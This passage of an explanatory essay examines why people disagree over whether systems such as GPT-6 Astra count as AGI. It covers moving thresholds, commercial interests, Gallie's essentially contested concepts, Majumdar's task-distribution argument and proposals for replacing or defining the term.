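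Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families, did all the scoring and wrote the claim, and acknowledges that independent scorers still need to try the method. Until they do, nobody can tell whether another person would reach the same verdicts. A second reader might also have sorted the definitions differently, because several combine two kinds of achievement. Agreement among scorers would not show which definition is correct, because the method checks what follows from a definition and whether it is fit for public use. The table for Astra has the same limits because it also depends on judgments about which result belongs to which criterion.

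### Do the newer models change the verdicts?

Two stronger models followed in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses, which slightly improves the result in the learning row. The games are as simple as before, so the new scores are little better than the original Astra's as evidence of other skills.

The verdict in the paid-work row stays the same, but the evidence for it is now better. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on Agents' Last Exam, but neither new model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and the original Astra presumably wouldn't have either. Neither model's results give a reason to change the verdicts on scored reasoning, bodies or emotions, where the main gap is that nobody has run a test.

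## Why do people disagree when they agree on the facts?

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. Aguilera Briones points out that the two sides in the argument that followed largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. Much the same happened two years later with OpenAI's o3. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI while others saw a marginal improvement.

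More testing would settle some current disagreements, such as whether GPT-6 Astra can read a face. It would not have settled these two.

### People want the word for different jobs

A laboratory may use the term AGI to set a research goal, a campaigner to warn of danger, a forecaster to name an event to predict, and a lawyer to set a condition in a contract. A definition that suits one of these purposes may not suit another. A loose definition suits a warning, because a warning has to come before the danger does. A contract needs a condition that neither side can dispute, which is why OpenAI and Microsoft first used a profit figure and later used dates.

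Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, suggest that rival definitions may answer different questions that use the same word. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. An engineer who wants a useful machine cares about human-level intelligence, while a scientist who wants to understand the mind may care more about human-like intelligence, so they could give opposite verdicts on Astra and both be right.

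Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, guess that people disagree about o3 because they judge it by the field they have in mind, and the gap between general ability and practical usefulness varies a lot between fields. In 2025, for example, o3 could do a decent job of comparing products for a shopper, but no company had released a useful agent for booking travel.

People who want the word for the same purpose also disagree, so saying what they want it for would not always settle the argument. For example, Chollet and Hendrycks both want to measure how far research has come, but Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, while Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten abilities.

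### Vagueness matters more up close

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area as a driver's destination. The name is precise enough for choosing a road from the other side of the country, but near the end of the journey the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Bostrom made a similar remark to TRT World in 2024, saying that the differences between definitions hardly mattered when AGI was far away, but "when you get closer to the surface, details of the terrain come into view".

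Metaculus forecasters expect about three years between weakly general AI and the version that must also assemble a model car. Someone in 1990 who expected both around 2030 could ignore that gap. In late 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI is less than a year away, so the gap is most of the remaining wait for the second milestone.

Helen Toner, in *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Toner argues that if AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Because progress has been uneven, the same model can easily meet one definition and fall far short of another.

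This probably best explains why the argument became so much louder in the 2020s, because the definitions had differed for decades without causing much trouble. It doesn't explain why people care which definition gets the name, since they rarely argue about the exact meaning of other loose terms, such as "the Bay Area."

### Do people move the threshold?

Another common complaint is that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance, including those in chess, Go and chatbots.

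Chess is the clearest documented case. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he told The New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

Hofstadter had predicted that only a general AI system would play chess as well as Deep Blue did, but Deep Blue was narrow AI. He openly changed his mind, explaining that a machine could get round deep thinking at chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He had good reason to drop chess as a test, because he had learnt that it didn't measure what he had thought.

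The same reply works for many later tests. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that any test of what a system can currently do measures both its ability and its exposure to the material. People don't consider an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject she has never encountered, and they shouldn't be very impressed by a model that has already seen the answers. Researchers are right to replace a test if they discover that a model was trained on its questions.

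But anybody can use this reply to dismiss any result. The simplest check is whether the critic raised the objection before the result came in. Block objected to judging intelligence by conversation in 1981, more than 40 years before a language model passed the Turing test, so he can't have invented the objection to avoid that result. It is easier to suspect this of a critic who accepted a test until a machine passed it.

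A criterion for AGI is also different from the tests used to apply it. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create benchmarks that are easy for people but impossible for AI. Under that criterion, designers are supposed to keep making new tests, so a new test doesn't mean the criterion has changed. The drawback is that people may fail to create such a benchmark only because they haven't tried hard enough.

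People who think AGI has arrived move thresholds too, usually by lowering them. According to TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*, Jensen Huang said on an earnings call that "for many tasks" we could say AGI had already been achieved. The founders of the field used the term "narrow AI" for a system that qualifies only for certain tasks.

### Who gains from which answer?

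Companies have an interest in announcing AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that company leaders have promised it within a few years, that company valuations may partly depend on those promises, and that a reputation for leading the field attracts customers and staff. Hanna and Bender (2025) go further in *The Myth of AGI*, describing AGI as a vague term that helps technology companies collect billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability.

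Companies can also gain by playing the term down. Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" when asked whether GPT-5 had brought it closer (Newsio, 2025). His reason was sound, since definitions differ and the nature of work keeps changing, but the answer also spared OpenAI from saying that GPT-5 had fallen short. Huang called AGI milestones "kind of senseless" on the earnings call and proposed asking whether AI was "generating profitable tokens", a measure that suits a company selling the chips that generate them.

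The same suspicion should apply to critics. Hanna and Bender published their book, *The AI Con*, only weeks before their article, and the book would have been harder to sell if AGI had looked real and imminent. Researchers who have spent years predicting that language models would fail also have reputations to protect.

Campaigners also have interests. A group that wants to ban superintelligence will find it easier to raise money if superintelligence seems close. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who warn of extinction and people who promise abundance both reinforce the idea of an all-powerful AI. The institute campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it too benefits if the public regards AGI as a sales pitch. Warnings don't always help the industry. According to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*, Huang complained in a podcast that "doomer" stories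 were frightening people away from investing in AI.

Interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they explain less than people often claim. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the company a reason to announce AGI, but OpenAI's president did so only after the payments no longer depended on it. The profit threshold and the need to keep Microsoft's goodwill may explain the delay. But if a company's interests can explain both announcing AGI and not announcing it, they don't predict much.

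A claim about AGI can be true even if the person making it has a stake in the debate. Almost everyone who knows enough to judge AGI works on AI, sells it, criticises it or campaigns about it, so a reader who ignored everyone with a stake would ignore almost all informed opinion.

### Is AGI a term of praise?

Calling something "intelligent" both describes and praises it. Philosophers call such words thick concepts. "Cruel" is another, because it both describes and condemns how someone acts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people cannot agree on what AGI is because their values conflict. For example, someone who thinks nursing is among the most important things people do will be reluctant to call a machine generally intelligent if it can't comfort a patient.

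Politicians use the term as praise more openly. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha objects that such language distorts people's understanding of the technology, whether the speaker promises a utopia or warns about rogue machines.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts, such as art and democracy, that people can argue about forever without anyone being confused. He listed seven conditions for them. Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence, and with it general intelligence, meets several of these conditions, but does not decide whether it meets all seven. The table gives a verdict on each condition.

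| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | mostly, although many people use it as a warning |
| The achievement has several parts | yes: reasoning, learning, memory and so on |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | yes |
| New circumstances can change what counts | yes: chatbots changed what people expected of conversation |
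| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | yes among researchers, less often in company announcements |
| All sides look back to a shared example | probably: the human mind |
| Competition between the sides helps to develop what the example stands for | partly: it has produced better tests |

The shared example is the hardest of Gallie's conditions to judge. Nearly everybody agrees that people have general intelligence, but they disagree about which human features a machine would need to share. That seems close to what Gallie had in mind, but his examples were traditions, such as a religion, whose followers try to live up to an original model. Most AI researchers treat the human mind as a standard to measure against, and some expect machines to surpass it.

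Aguilera Briones concludes that we cannot rely on more evidence about what AI can do to end the disagreement. This is right about systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others, but it may be too pessimistic in the long run. Nobody thinks Deep Blue was an AGI. If one machine could talk, learn, cook, console a friend and do any job as well as a typical adult, almost everybody would call it an AGI, except those who, like Feser, think that no behaviour could be enough. People disagree about the systems in between, so the disagreement should shrink as AI's weakest abilities improve.

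Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, point to work on privacy, which is a contested concept like art and democracy. That work found that disagreement can be useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

### Is there any fact to find?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the more radical claim that "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a list of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. The argument depends mostly on the second item, which Majumdar calls the task distribution.

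One of Majumdar's nine conditions for AGI is breadth. If someone picks a task at random from the distribution, the condition is:

chance that the system reaches the pass mark ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose δ is 10%, and a system succeeds at 98% of desk tasks and 40% of household tasks.

- If 95% of the tasks are desk tasks, it succeeds at 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1% of them, so it has enough breadth.
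- If half are household tasks, it succeeds at 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 40 = 69%, so it doesn't.

Both mixtures are reasonable, one for an office worker and the other for someone who also runs a home. The example supports Majumdar's main claim better than the paper's own proof, which uses two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. A mixture of one task isn't general, so if that task were multiplication, a pocket calculator would meet the breadth condition, which Majumdar introduced to exclude systems that are good at only one thing.

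Majumdar's second theorem is supposed to show that an "arbitrarily small" change in the task distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but this is true only of a system that barely qualifies. Moving 3% of the weight from some tasks to others can raise the failure rate by at most three percentage points. If the definition allows a 10% failure rate, a system that fails 2% of the time still qualifies after any change of up to eight points. Majumdar's proof requires a change larger than the entire failure rate the definition allows.

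Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest average score, over every possible mixture of a fixed list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. It follows that a system above the pass mark on every task is above it under every mixture. A definition could therefore avoid depending on the mixture by requiring a pass on every task, although the paper concludes that AGI cannot be independent of the mixture. *A Definition of AGI* takes roughly this approach by requiring full marks on all ten abilities. This standard is very strict, and somebody still has to choose the list.

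An earlier definition by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has the same problem. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, giving more weight to simple ones. How simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that a suitable choice of language can make any software agent count as the most intelligent possible.

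There are still facts to find out. "Tall" is also relative, since a tall jockey would be a short basketball player, but once someone has named the group, we can settle the question by measuring. And a person who is seven feet tall is tall in any ordinary group. Likewise, if a system succeeded at 95% of desk tasks and 95% of household tasks, the mix of the two would make no difference. The choice of tasks matters so much because current systems are much better at some tasks than others.

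Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program could examine the code of any possible system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. People testing a particular system don't need such a program. A driving examiner can't prove that a candidate will never crash, but an hour on the road still gives some evidence of how well the candidate drives.

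### What to do with the word

Il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l'AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos'è* reports that LeCun prefers the terms "advanced" or "human-level" AI to "AGI". He is right that human intelligence has limits, but "general" doesn't have to mean unlimited. A general practitioner, for example, can't perform heart surgery. "Human-level" also leaves open which people and which tasks, and "advanced" is even vaguer.

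Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues want the field to stop using AGI as its guiding goal for a different reason. They describe six "traps" that the term makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides that people want different things. In another, "generality debt", researchers use a system's being "general" to put off deciding what it is for. In a "goal lottery", luck or money determines which goals researchers pursue, as when they chase the top score on a popular benchmark. The other three are bad experiments built on vague concepts, value judgments presented as technical ones, and the exclusion of outside communities and experts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

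They admit that they can't rule out a better definition that would avoid the traps. But they argue that people who adopt AGI as a goal usually want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. This argument is persuasive for research goals, but less so for forecasts and laws, which sometimes need a word for broad ability. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

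Narayanan and Kapoor argue against treating AGI as a milestone. The explosion of the atomic bomb was unmistakable and had immediate effects, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. Businesses take decades to make full use of a new technology, and how much power an AI has depends on what people allow it to do. An announcement of AGI would therefore give companies and governments no reason to act differently, and people could tell only in retrospect whether a system had transformed the economy.

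This argument works well against definitions based on economic impact. It works less well against definitions based on ability, because examiners could compare a new model with a sample of adults on the day of its release. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such systems would be AGI or very close to it. Narayanan could accept this and still deny that they would arrive suddenly.

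A more serious challenge is that AI might speed up AI research so much that people have no time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor already wanted early warning of this in 2025, but said that definitions of AGI don't capture it. By November 2026 they were making it a research priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a non-profit that will test whether AI can do open-ended research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. If later agents pass, the date that matters will be when they passed, whether or not anybody calls them AGI.

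**Naming the specific ability.** Toner recommends more precise terms, with "superintelligence" as a simple choice for AI far beyond today's, because it is still distant enough for a vague word to be useful. The person who reposted Toner's essay on the forum LessWrong partly disagrees, arguing that superintelligence may be close in some fields. If so, the word will soon have the same problem as "AGI", and bills to ban superintelligence suggest that it already does.

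Forecasters have tried for years to define milestones more precisely. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the "point of no return", after which people working to reduce AI's risks could no longer do much. It finds fault with both, because the first would come too late to be a useful warning and the second might happen gradually. Still, a specific prediction can be shown to be wrong, which is a large advantage over predicting AGI. A company choosing software or a regulator worried about cyberattacks is nearly always better off asking about a specific ability.

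Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks the purpose of a definition is to pick out an important concept, so he doesn't mind if someone calls Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI. He adds that if AGI means a system that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job, it clearly hasn't arrived. Writers can keep using the word "AGI" if they state their definition, so that readers can check each claim.

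The weakness of this proposal is that definitions get left out or altered. Huang's "AGI has arrived" contained no definition, and Mindplex's article against the Statement on Superintelligence omitted two important words from the definition it criticised. But a writer can state a definition in one sentence without anyone else's cooperation. The other proposals depend on people changing how they speak, and companies, newspapers and legislators show no sign of giving up the word.
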